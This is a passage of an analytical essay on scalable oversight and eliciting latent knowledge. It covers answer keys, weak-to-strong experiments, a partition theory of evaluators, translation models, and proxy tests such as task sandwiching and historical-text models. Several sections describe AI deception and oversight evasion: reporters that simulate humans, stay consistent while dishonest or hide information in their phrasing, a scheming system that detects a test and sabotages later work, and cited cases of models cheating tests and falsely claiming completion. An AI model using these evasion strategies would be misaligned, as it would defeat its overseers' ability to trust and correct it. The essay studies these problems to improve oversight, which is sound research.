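Burns and colleagues obtain their ceiling by training the strong model on the answer key, and write that the result should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". In the blade example, the experimenters would have to train the ceiling model on the engineers' labels. It would learn the engineers' errors too, and so be another copier. The machine's knowledge about the 60 blades would then count as a shortfall against this ceiling.

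A score of 94 per cent also does not identify the honest student, because a careless copier that slips on 60 ordinary blades scores the same. The experimenters could go through the disagreements one by one, but they would judge each with the theory that produced the labels. If the missing variable matters for only one blade in 1,000, the honest student loses a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. The test would still not distinguish it from the copier, even though that blade might be an important one.

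### How well the experiments fit the argument

All three setups score answers against a key, and so does later work. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends withholding the true answers in some domain and then allowing nearly anything that raises performance there. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) comes somewhat closer to the missing case because it addresses the concern that people will have to supervise a model on data that is both complex and unfamiliar to them. But the goal is still to approach the performance of a model trained on ground-truth labels, so correct labels for the unfamiliar data must already exist.

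*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses the answer key to determine what a model knows. The method trains a strong model on its own answer when a classifier predicts that the model knows the answer, and on the weak supervisor's label otherwise. To train the classifier, the researchers compare the strong model's predictions with the ground-truth labels of existing datasets. If the key were wrong and the model right, this comparison would mark the model as not knowing the answer, and the classifier would learn to choose the weak supervisor's label in similar cases.

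The human-written answer keys for reward modelling, sandwiching and the language datasets contain only distinctions that people can draw, as the argument claims. The same is true of the keys for the mazes and strings of digits, and probably for the chess puzzles, although software supplied those answers. The argument therefore requires that no answer in the key depend on a distinction people cannot draw, whether a person or software supplied the answer.

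The claim that a score needs an answer key is easier to dispute, because one can also score a model on whether its answers are consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues consider running a predictor on many inputs and looking for suspicious patterns in the reporter's answers. For example, two nearly identical scenes might both involve tampering that is obvious in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene may be reporting what people would notice.

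Commenters on another post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, disagreed about how much such checks could achieve. One thought that stricter checks would eliminate most ways of answering badly, until telling the truth may be the easiest way to pass them all. Another replied that a model could be coherent but often inaccurate, and that its training would be compatible with any degree of inaccuracy. The blade example supports the second view. The engineers' theory is wrong about 60 blades, but it need not contradict itself, so a copier that applies it faithfully could pass every consistency check. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar difficulty, that a dishonest reporter can work to appear consistent.

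### A test can model a case it does not contain

Even if every step of the argument is right, and no item in the experiment depends on a concept people lack, we might still learn something from the experiment about items that do. Shipbuilders, for example, learn how a large ship will behave at sea by towing a small hull through a tank of water.

In weak-to-strong experiments, the small model stands in for all of humanity. It may lack concepts that the large model has, and its labels don't improve just because people have those concepts too. If a student's ability to go beyond its supervisor depends only on how the two differ, then the experiment does model the supervision of AI systems that use concepts people lack, and the human labels serve only to measure the result.

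The stronger conclusion therefore requires a further premise, that whether any person has the concept affects the training. Pretraining leakage is one reason to believe this, but the size of the effect is an empirical question that arguments about answer keys can't settle.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* describes a puzzle about human values. If a system learned only from people's answers to objective questions and could still extend their concepts correctly to questions of value, where did the information about values come from? One commenter's first reaction was that it came from the system's ability to generalize, together with the assumption that there is a true boundary for it to find. Whether or not that answer is adequate for values, a student does bring its own representations to the task, so the labels need not contain everything it learns to report. The argument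 from the answer key omits this, and concerns only whether the experimenters could confirm that the student had reported those representations correctly.

### Who makes the argument

Several researchers make parts of this argument but usually draw a different conclusion. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* says that, by definition, nobody can study oversight directly on the tasks that matter, because nobody would know whether the system had achieved its goal. It gives this as a reason to use sandwiching, in the hope that the results will carry over to those tasks. Burns and colleagues likewise accept that they can't study the problem directly and offer their experiments as an analogy.

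*AI alignment as a translation problem* comes closer to rejecting the setups. It expects AI systems to perceive much about the world that people don't, and concludes that the problem is translation between AI and people rather than weak-to-strong generalization, with people doing more of the learning. It objects to the framing but doesn't mention answer keys. In the discussion about honesty, the more sceptical participant was pessimistic about people who speak no French supervising a model's answers about French, and "substantially more pessimistic" about people supervising answers about the signals that neural networks pass to one another, since people at least have intuitions about how a human language works. On that view, success with French would be weak evidence about the harder case, though the participant didn't say it would be no evidence.

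Christiano and colleagues are the most explicit about the limits of human labels, but they are writing about training a reporter, not about scoring experiments. The full argument, that an experiment scored against a human answer key cannot contain the missing case, is a reconstruction from these works, none of which makes it in full.

### The partition theory

The claim that a grader can mark only the distinctions it can draw has a general, mathematical counterpart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a preprint from October, proposes a theory of what any evaluator can establish about any system from its behaviour. The preprint has a single author, and other researchers have had hardly any time to examine it, but its central proofs are short and use standard tools.

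The theory describes an agent by which inputs it can tell apart. Each agent *A* has a perception map *P*<sub>A</sub>, which takes an input to what the agent perceives. Two inputs *s* and *s′* look the same to *A* when *P*<sub>A</sub>(*s*) = *P*<sub>A</sub>(*s′*). The agent's partition divides all inputs into cells, each containing inputs that look the same to it. An agent *B* is at least as sharp as *A* if each of *B*'s cells lies inside one of *A*'s, which means that *B* can separate any two inputs that *A* can. Two agents are incomparable if each separates some inputs that the other confuses. Mahran expects agents that are built differently to usually be incomparable.

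Much of the argument relies on the axiom that an agent's output depends on the input only through what the agent perceives. The agent must therefore respond in the same way to all inputs in a cell, meaning inputs that look the same to it. This applies to graders too. A test consists of cases and, for each case, a set of acceptable replies. An evaluator can grade the test, in Mahran's sense, if any two cases that look the same to the evaluator have the same acceptable replies.

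If a system can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, it can ignore any extra distinctions and behave exactly as an agent with only the evaluator's distinctions would. It can also pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided every case has an acceptable reply. If the system confuses two inputs that the evaluator can tell apart, it must give both the same reply, so it fails on at least one of them when no reply is acceptable for both.

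Corollary 11 combines the two using what Mahran calls the echo test. The evaluator sends an input, and the system passes if it returns something that looks the same to the evaluator. If it passes on every input, the evaluator can conclude that the system draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and possibly many more. If a system fails on some input even though it passes whenever it can, it must be confusing a pair that the evaluator tells apart. Testing therefore gives a lower limit on what the system can tell apart, but the only upper limit comes from the pairs that such failures expose.

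Mahran's example uses worked solutions to a problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible inputs. The judge reads only the final answer, so its partition has ten cells, each holding one valid and one flawed solution. One system reads the reasoning and another doesn't, but both reply with a valid solution that has the same final answer as the input. Their replies are identical on all twenty inputs, so the judge can't tell which system reads the reasoning. A third system mistakes 8 for 3, and the judge catches it. A second observer who reads only the reasoning splits every cell in two. Together, the two observers can establish that a cooperative system reads the reasoning, which the judge alone could not.

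Turbine blades fit the same scheme if two blades look alike to the engineers but only one will crack. Any test that the engineers can grade, in Mahran's sense, has the same acceptable replies for both blades, while a correct test does not. Mahran points out that a grader in this position will wrongly accept or reject some reply, as happens with the mislabelled blades.

Mahran contrasts this theory with *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which models how the chance of successful oversight changes as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. That paper examines four games: Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. Mahran's theory gives no probabilities. It holds that, whatever the gap in capability, an overseer cannot certify that a system lacks some distinction or ability when the system may not be cooperating. Questioning the system harder doesn't help, because a sharp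 enough system can keep imitating one that lacks it. A sharper evaluator can establish more, but it meets the same obstacle at its own limit. Oversight could therefore succeed nearly every time and still be unable to certify that a distinction or ability is absent.

### What the theory adds to the problem of latent knowledge

Mahran briefly connects the theory to ELK in the survey of related work. The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on the training data. One reading of Corollary 11 is that the overseer's own limits prevent this data from separating the two.

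The corollary fits this case only loosely. It allows for a more capable system that behaves like a less capable one on every input, whereas the two reporters agree only on the training cases. When they disagree elsewhere, the owners can see the disagreement but cannot tell which reporter is right. The owners also don't need to prove that the predictor lacks any knowledge, because they assumed from the start that it knows more than they do.

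An appendix to the preprint describes a case closer to that of people supervising a system whose concepts they lack. Suppose an agent sees a supervisor reply differently to two inputs that look identical to the agent. The agent learns that the supervisor draws a distinction the agent cannot, but not that the supervisor's replies are correct. If people take the agent's place and a superhuman system takes the supervisor's, the argument from the answer key needs a small correction. People could discover from the system's behaviour that it separates cases they can't, but they could not learn from a score based on their own labels whether it was right to do so.

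The theory rests on several idealizations. It assumes that the system carries no memory from one question to the next, and it counts any randomness in the system's replies as part of the input. It also treats perception as all or nothing, while real systems often half-distinguish things, and Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to that case. Establishing the lower limit requires trying every input, which is infeasible for the evaluator. The result about imitation shows that a suitable way of responding exists, but not that the system could compute it or would know enough about the evaluator to try. The argument from the answer key assumes much less, only that a grader's verdict cannot vary between cases that look the same to the grader.

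A more serious limitation here is that telling things apart is different from having a concept. Mahran counts copying as a form of perception, so a system that can repeat any input word for word has the finest possible partition of inputs, whatever it understands. By that standard, the engineers can already separate all 1,000 blades because no two drawings are the same, but they don't know which differences matter. Christiano and colleagues' vault owners are in the same position when they can see repeated access to one location in memory but attach no importance to it.

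The theorem applies if we define the engineers' perception as whatever their theory of fatigue takes into account, much as Mahran's judge has a rubric that covers only the final answer. But choosing that partition already means assuming that people cannot get beyond their present concepts, so the theorem adds little. Mahran is clear that the results bound what a system can distinguish, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence.

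### Which tests escape

The same observation limits the scope of the argument from the answer key. On Mahran's definition, a judge can grade a benchmark against reference answers if it can tell apart any two items whose reference answers differ, even if it doesn't understand why they differ. An engineer with a list of serial numbers and a record of which blades cracked could therefore score the honest student at 100 per cent and the copier at 94 without acquiring any concept of the hidden variable.

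The argument covers experiments whose answers come from human judgement, or from a program that applies concepts people already have. It doesn't cover every proxy setup, because games, proofs or physical experiments might supply answers that no person could have worked out. Christiano and colleagues similarly write that true labels from some source other than the people watching would help them, because cases that fool the watchers would then count against the human simulator. The strategies they go on to reject for obtaining such labels all rely on human understanding in some way.

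The record of cracked blades also has limits. A student might get the 60 right without using the variable the machine tracks, and the score wouldn't show this. And the record covers only whether a blade will crack, which the engineers thought to ask, so it can't be used to test whether a system would report something that people have no way to ask about.

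## The view that supervisors need answers only in human terms

The turbine engineers wanted to know which blades would crack, and a correct list from a machine that used the hidden variable would have satisfied them. Some researchers think supervision in general is like this, because people supervise an AI system to protect things they care about and already have concepts for. The system can then reason in concepts people lack, as long as it reports its conclusions in human terms. The Alignment Research Center describes the goal of ELK similarly, as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly.

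### The assumption that a translation exists

One reader of the contest announcement was confused by ARC's statement that all its counterexamples came from a mismatch between two Bayes nets. The reply explained that a mismatch doesn't mean the AI lacks the human concept. ARC always assumes that a correct translation into everyday objects exists and that the AI could find it fairly easily. If an AI modelled the world as hyper-strings in a four-dimensional manifold, its model would still describe a universe containing tables and apples. Physicists can move between quantum mechanics, Newtonian mechanics and ordinary talk about tables, and an AI clever enough to discover the stranger physics could presumably do the same.

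ARC worries that even when translating is easy, simulating a person may be easier still, and training may favour simulation. On this account, strange concepts matter because they make translating harder.

The assumption is most plausible for physics, where the small-scale facts determine the large-scale ones. It is less obvious for the imagined theory of memes and sociology that never refers to individuals, since such a theory might not determine what any particular person believes. ARC can answer that ELK concerns only what a model knows, and that a model has no latent knowledge of the diamond if nothing in its computation tracks the diamond.

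### Why narrow answers might be enough

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation, which covers only clear questions that people already understand, is enough to supervise even a superhuman system. They most want to know why people in a predicted future look safe. In the ordinary explanation, the AI met people's needs, they went on living normally, and working sensors recorded them. But the same footage could come from a camera pointed at a moving picture, from automata built to look human, or from actors trained to seem happy. In all these cases, someone has done extra work to make things look normal. The reporter has to reveal that the ordinary explanation is false, but not what happened instead.

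They apply this to an AI that models the world as constantly changing fields and has no notion of a lasting object. Someone asks it whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes if nothing has happened to the chair, because the chair's persistence is her explanation of why it looks the same. If someone has swapped the chair for an identical one, the AI would be plainly wrong to say the same chair has been there all along, even if the swap relied on principles nobody understands.

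Asking about causes can also help when a concept has unclear boundaries. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, people may disagree about whether it is a strawberry. They can instead ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. An object with no such history fails the test, and people don't have to decide which arrangements of atoms are strawberries.

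It can be argued that answers in human terms are enough even for questions about values. Human values belong to people, so an outcome that people could never endorse, however long they thought about it, can hardly be what they want. Anything that bears on their values must then be something they could come to understand. The weakness of this argument is that a supervisor has to decide now, possibly before people have reached that understanding. Christiano and colleagues accept that judging whether an alien form of life matters morally, for instance, might require concepts that people don't yet have.

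Their answer is to hand such decisions to people's future selves, in a rough procedure that assumes someone has already solved ELK:

1. The AI considers many possible futures, and a person asks about the next 24 hours in each.
2. She picks the future person she would most trust to decide next, usually a version of herself. If she misses a meal in one future and eats in another, she will probably prefer the version who ate.
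3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, and repeats this many times.
4. It chooses the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

Each person in the chain only has to answer questions they can understand, but people late in the chain may understand far more than the first person, and small errors could accumulate along the way. Christiano and colleagues reply that people run this risk without AI too, since what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow. That reply is fair for ordinary drift but less reassuring if an AI can influence people by means they have no concept of. Christiano and colleagues treat such subtle manipulation as a separate problem. The procedure also assumes that people are fairly easy to keep safe, and that they will accept AI systems doing only the basics while they work out what they want.

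If this view is right, a proxy setup can use questions people already know how to ask, as long as the model answers them in an unfamiliar way. For example, a machine might use a hidden variable to predict whether a blade will crack. People could write the questions, but because of the argument from the answer key, experimenters would need another source for the answers. They would also need evidence beyond a score that the model's method was unfamiliar.

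### A formal model of translation

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, examines what a translation would make possible. It starts from a problem with learning values from human feedback. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it hovered between the ball and the camera instead, and people approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A system with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

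In the model, a person cares about certain features of an episode, meaning a complete run of the AI's behaviour. The list λ(ξ) gives the true strength of each feature in episode ξ, and the list *R* gives how much the person likes or dislikes each one. The episode's value is

*G*(ξ) = λ(ξ) · *R*

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The person sees only an observation *o*, forms a belief ε(*o*) about the strengths, and gives the feedback ε(*o*) · *R*. She may be unable to work out the true strengths even when she can see everything. If the AI proposes a mathematical proof, for example, she may care whether it is correct and be unable to tell.

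A human belief model consists of the features, the two functions λ and ε, and the set of reward lists that *R* might be. It is complete if all the reward lists in that set that fit the person's feedback agree on the value of every episode. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and fails to notice a vulnerability in one of them. We can't tell from her feedback what she thinks of vulnerabilities, and a reward list that favors them fits it. If she also rates a fifth block whose vulnerability she notices, we can work out her values, even though she is still wrong about the earlier block.

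Nobody can write down a real person's features, so Lang and Forré consider a substitute model with its own features. The substitute covers the person's model if, for every reward list permitted in her model, there is one permitted in the substitute that gives the same value to every episode and the same feedback on every observation. They prove that if the substitute covers her model and is complete, then any of its reward lists that reproduces her feedback also gives the true value of every episode.

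A translation is one way to guarantee covering. Write λ̂ and ε̂ for the true strengths and the person's beliefs as the substitute describes them. The translation is a linear map Ψ, one that only multiplies the substitute's features by fixed numbers and adds them up, such that

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every episode, and Ψ(ε̂(*o*)) = ε(*o*) for every observation.

A related map, in the opposite direction, converts the person's reward lists into the substitute's. Lang and Forré call this map a morphism if it preserves both values and feedback, and they show that covering holds exactly when a morphism exists.

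A small invented example shows how this works. The owner of a vault cares about two things. She gives 10 points if the diamond is there and takes away 3 if the building suffers damage. The machine has no feature for the diamond. It has a feature for damage and two others, P and Q, that nobody has words for, and the diamond is in the vault exactly when one of these two is present. The translation is

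Ψ(*p*, *q*, *d*) = (*p* + *q*, *d*)

| Episode | Machine's features (P, Q, damage) | Owner's belief, in the machine's features | Her feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, state P | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Diamond safe, state Q, building damaged | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 7 | 7 |
| Diamond safe, state Q | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Diamond stolen, fake left in its place | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 |

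The machine looks for rewards on P, Q and damage that would produce her feedback. It infers that P is worth 10 from the first episode, that Q is worth 10 from the third, and then that damage is worth −3 from the second. These rewards make the theft worth 0, although she gave it 10 because the fake deceived her. The machine has recovered her values even though it lacks her concept of a diamond and she has never heard of P or Q.

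Covering would not have been enough if she had never rated the third episode. Her other ratings would show only that Q and damage together are worth 7. A reward of 5 for Q and 2 for damage also fits that total, so the machine might infer that she likes damage. Telling the machine in advance that she values P and Q equally would restore completeness. Covering itself fails if the machine's features are the same whether the vault holds a diamond or a lump of graphite, because no reward based on those features could assign the two different values.

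The theorem describes what a translation achieves but does not show that one exists. It also relies on a correct record of the person's beliefs, including the entry showing that the fake fooled her. Lang and Forré tentatively propose that adapted foundation models might supply both the features and the beliefs. They draw on work with sparse autoencoders, which linearly map a language model's internal activity onto features people can interpret. The claim that only human features matter is an assumption here, because their model defines an episode's value as a sum over the person's own features.

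### Many translations fit the same answers

Suppose the vault machine has one more feature, *s*, which is 1 when the footage shows a diamond and 0 when it doesn't. The owner trains a reporter on cases without tampering, so *p* + *q* and *s* are always equal. The reporter can answer her question about the diamond with *p* + *q*, with *s*, or with any mixture

*w*(*p* + *q*) + (1 − *w*)*s*

and it will match every label whatever number *w* is. When a thief leaves a convincing fake, *p* + *q* is 0 and *s* is 1, so the mixture gives 1 − *w*. The training labels allow every answer from "gone" to "safe".

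Readers of the contest announcement raised this objection in more general terms. One argued that in the worst case many mappings from the predictor's internal state to the answers have zero loss, so only a prior belief about which mapping is right can decide between them. Another imagined two worlds in which people ask whether there is a diamond in the room. In one world they mean the question literally, and in the other they mean to ask whether they believe there is a diamond. If people in neither world can construct a situation where the two questions have different answers, both worlds produce the same training set, and a reporter can't infer from the labels which world it is in.

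A defender can reply that people would recognise the right mapping when they saw it. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the code of a simulation we live in. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules ourselves, but with the code and a rendered video, we might match its parts to familiar things in a few years. The true mapping could "click into place" once we had it. Christiano and colleagues don't count this as a solution, because they want a description of how people would recognise the right mapping for any Bayes net they might receive. Matching the code to everyday objects would be impressive evidence, but the footage mapping also matches everyday objects in every case people can check.

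### Penalties on dishonest reporters

Another way to choose between mappings that fit equally well is to add a penalty to the training loss, so that training favours the reporter with the lower penalty. For each penalty they tried, Christiano and colleagues looked for a possible world in which that penalty would favour the simulator.

Penalizing complexity should favour the translator while the two ontologies are close, since it doesn't need a whole model of human reasoning. Researchers could even train a separate reporter for each kind of question, so that each translator had to find only a few concepts. But even these translators get more complex as the ontologies diverge, while the simulator doesn't. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to rigid bodies. With enough layers, translating even one kind of question takes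 a more complex reporter than simulating a person does. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world has a limited number of layers, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect. The vault machine is a small example of the problem, since *p* + *q* uses two features and *s* uses one.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing the reporter's computation time. The simulator must reason through the human net to answer even a simple question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The lookup might still be slow in a predictor with 10<sup>13</sup> variables, but the advantage of reusing the predictor's reasoning could grow with the predictor. The penalty fails if the training cases don't need much human reasoning, because simulating a person then takes little computation. Very hard cases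 don't necessarily help, since both reporters could fail on an encrypted message. They found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones and left open whether a well-chosen dataset could give the translator a lasting advantage.

A refinement penalizes reporters for relying on results that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief took the diamond. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the footage, because a visible rip would change what people believe. But suppose another thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but he may or may not take it. A reporter could save time by stopping as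 soon as it can tell either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. It would then stop before the theft and report that the diamond is safe, and training can favour this shortcut if it ever helps.

The simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it would work with many different predictors, while a translator depends on the details of one. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could avoid this penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. The check adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, such as a large simulation of atoms that all follow the same few laws. Penalizing inconsistent answers may also fail. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter can always find some way to look consistent,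 though they call their argument "very far from watertight".

The contest brought in 197 more proposals, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe the main families. One winning idea was to require that small changes in the world produce small changes in the answers. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might put up his screen faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator reports every theft, while the simulator abruptly switches to "safe" once the screen goes up too fast to see. But it is difficult to measure how small a change is. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes the world it describes.

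Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, because true answers should be useful. A dishonest reporter could still earn the reward by hiding information in its phrasing or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Limiting the possible answers and requiring consistency would block simple versions of this. To defeat the improved proposals, ARC had to make the further pessimistic assumption that a reporter can efficiently hide information in its choice among stories that fit the footage.

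Each counterexample describes a world in which a method could fail, but nobody has shown that real systems are like that, which is some comfort to holders of the view. In 2021 Paul Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a more pessimistic position. According to this post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the ontologies of AI systems to become more alien as the systems grow more powerful, and any translation to break down when a system optimizes hard enough. The post puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right on the underlying disagreement at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

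The counterexamples also show that an unfamiliar route is not enough for a good proxy. They depend on translation being harder than simulating the supervisor. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the reverse may well have been true, since pretraining leakage should make translation easy and the small models' mistakes were hard to imitate. A method can work well under those conditions and still fail when translation is harder than simulation. To model the difficult case, experimenters would need a supervisor that the student can easily imitate and an answer that is very hard to extract from the student's own representations.

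### Arguments that people cannot evaluate

Some questions are simple to state even though nobody can check the reasons for the answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents do the research that makes their successors safe. Each generation of agents helps to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy the next generation, which then joins the work on the one after. The researchers argue that such an assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

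At first people would put the assessments together themselves. As agents take over more of the work, Bowkis and colleagues expect the assessments to increasingly use concepts and structures that people don't know, and some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow. Reviewers would then be unable to find the errors. Training on their approval would make this worse, because the remaining mistakes would be the ones people are least likely to notice. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here that might happen only after the developers had deployed a dangerous system.

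This is a forecast, and the evidence for it so far concerns errors that people can catch rather than arguments beyond human understanding. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

On this view, people don't need to follow the argument if they have an honest reporter. They can ask it whether the next system is safe, or whether step 40 of the argument is valid, and act on the answer. ELK aims to provide such a reporter, which would help whenever an agent knows about a flaw and doesn't mention it.

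An honest reporter would not help when the agent itself is mistaken, because it would confirm any argument that the agent wrongly believes is sound. Consulting more agents may not help much either. Suppose three lines of evidence each have a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If they are independent, all three mislead people one time in a thousand. If they all depend on the same assumption and mislead people only when it is wrong, all three do so one time in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more of its errors than human research does, because the agents have weights, training data and training methods in common. They also think that existing proposals for breaking hard judgements into easier ones have no good way of handling shared errors.

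Narrow elicitation is also poorly suited to determining whether a system is scheming. Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond because its location is a fact about the outside world, and they contrast questions about it with claims about what an AI is "trying" to do. The safety assessment has to settle a claim of the second kind. People also need grounds for thinking that a reporter is honest before they can rely on its answer, and those grounds may come from AI-written research that nobody can follow.

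## The view that better-designed tests can narrow the gap

Experimenters could choose supervisors who lack a particular concept and reserve that concept for scoring. They could also replace the small model with human supervisors and use a proof checker or a laboratory instrument, rather than people, to determine who was right. On this view, the argument from the answer key is a reason to design better tests, and the value of each design depends on how close it comes to the central case in ELK.

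### Taking a subject out of the training data

Ordinary sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments deliberately weaken the supervisor, and it is hard to know by how much they should. A layperson may fall short of a doctor in different ways than the best researchers fall short on an unsolved problem.

A proposal called task sandwiching keeps the supervisors as capable as they would be in real use and changes the subject instead. Suppose developers want an AI to help with alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They would first try their method on string theory, a branch of theoretical physics:

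1. Remove string theory from the AI's training data.
2. Train the AI just as they would for alignment research, but on string theory. The supervisors are people who know about as much string theory as the best alignment researchers know about alignment, which the proposal takes to be not much.
3. Use the withheld knowledge of string theory to judge whether the AI's work was any good.

Physicists have studied string theory so much that they can judge far more than the supervisors can. Developers could run the test on the model they plan to use and repeat it with other subjects. If the method works for many subjects, it should also work for alignment research, unless something about alignment research makes the AI behave differently.

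In principle, this design deals with pretraining leakage and imitation saliency, since the AI has read nothing about string theory and its supervisors are people. The physicists will notice if the AI learns to produce physics that merely impresses laypeople.

Removing the subject may be the hardest part. String theory shares much of its mathematics with the rest of physics, so experimenters would have to decide how much of that mathematics to remove too. Removing too little would leave the AI with most of the answer, while removing too much would deprive it of tools it would have in alignment research. The test could also miss rare but catastrophic failures, because developers can't run it for as long as they will use the AI. They could partly compensate by including more of the situations where they expect such failures. An AI with a hidden objective might also recognise the test and do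 good physics, then deliberately do bad work in alignment research.

Ansh's LessWrong post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* makes a related proposal about training. Ansh doubts the common assumption that tasks people can't evaluate are systematically harder than tasks they can evaluate or do themselves. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as making very powerful AI safe, and people may be better at it only because they have put more work into it. Developers could therefore train an AI on difficult subjects where people can give reliable feedback, and hope that what it learns carries over to a new subject of similar difficulty.

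Ansh's intuition is that generalizing to a fairly similar subject, such as another branch of computer science, will be easier than generalizing from easy problems to hard ones. Ansh would probably expect the opposite for a jump from cryptography to population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them. Ansh thinks that developers will eventually need AI systems to generalize to harder problems as well.

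The premise of this proposal is that people lack certain concepts only because of which subjects they happen to have worked on. That may be true of alignment research, which is young. If so, a mature subject is a fair stand-in for it, because people lacked that subject's concepts too until they did the work. But people may lack other concepts because no feasible amount of explanation would let them understand those concepts. Cryptography is a poor guide to such cases, since people came up with everything in it. Tests that withhold string theory or cryptography belong in the first row of the opening table, where the supervisor lacks a concept that other people have.

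### Models that have read only old text

Experimenters can also train a language model only on text written before a chosen year, an approach proposed in *Vintage Large Language Models*, the transcript of a short talk. A model trained on text up to 1989 could try to reinvent the web or quantum computing. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

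In these proposals, the historical model stands in for the AI. It could also serve as the supervisor, representing a whole population that lacked a concept. Suppose a model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier labels a large set of questions, and a modern model is trained on those labels. One test question asks how long the sun has been shining. Nineteenth-century physicists thought the sun shone because it was shrinking, which could have powered it for only tens of millions of years. The sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and its heat comes from nuclear fusion, a concept nobody had in 1913. The modern model will give the old figure if it has learned to imitate its supervisor, and the modern figure if it has learned to answer from its own knowledge.

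This is like the turbine example, except that we can look up where the science of 1913 was mistaken, while the engineers had no way to find the 60 wrong labels.

#### How well the models forget

Several groups have trained models of this kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. The team removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from the scanned books because these could carry information from later years. Teaching the model to follow instructions could also introduce later information, since people or modern AI systems usually write the example answers. The team therefore accepted an answer only if its words, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this", came from a particular passage written before the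 cutoff.

To check the result, they measured how many bits per byte each model needed to encode descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. This number is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. It rose for the historical models after their cutoff dates but stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model.

Some later knowledge still gets into these models. Levine and colleagues trained their model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931 and filtered out documents that looked anachronistic. Its answers still include some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. *Vintage Large Language Models* accepts that nobody can remove every trace of the future, if only because later generations decided which documents to keep.

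Fine-tuning a modern model on old text would be far cheaper, but it doesn't remove what the model already knows. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on passages from 1905 to 1914. Its output fooled a program that estimates when a text was written. They also showed expert readers a genuine passage alongside answers from three models and asked which was genuine. The readers picked the real passage 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation of the past may require training on old text from the start.

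In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) fine-tuned a modern seven-billion-parameter model on works from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's *Almagest*. The share of its completions that clearly supported a moving Earth or a sun-centred system fell from 21.4 to 2.7 per cent, while the share that used premodern explanations, such as celestial spheres, rose from 35.2 to 65.4 per cent. Yet when the model wrote in this older style, it was no more likely than before to place the Earth at the centre. One completion, written like an old treatise, attributed the sun's yearly path to the Earth's motion. A supervisor trained this way could sound ignorant of modern astronomy but still pass some of it on through its labels.

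#### Has anyone used one as a supervisor?

No published experiment appears to have used a model trained only on historical text to supervise a modern one. Levine and colleagues hope to use their historical models as judges, but for training other historical models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits.

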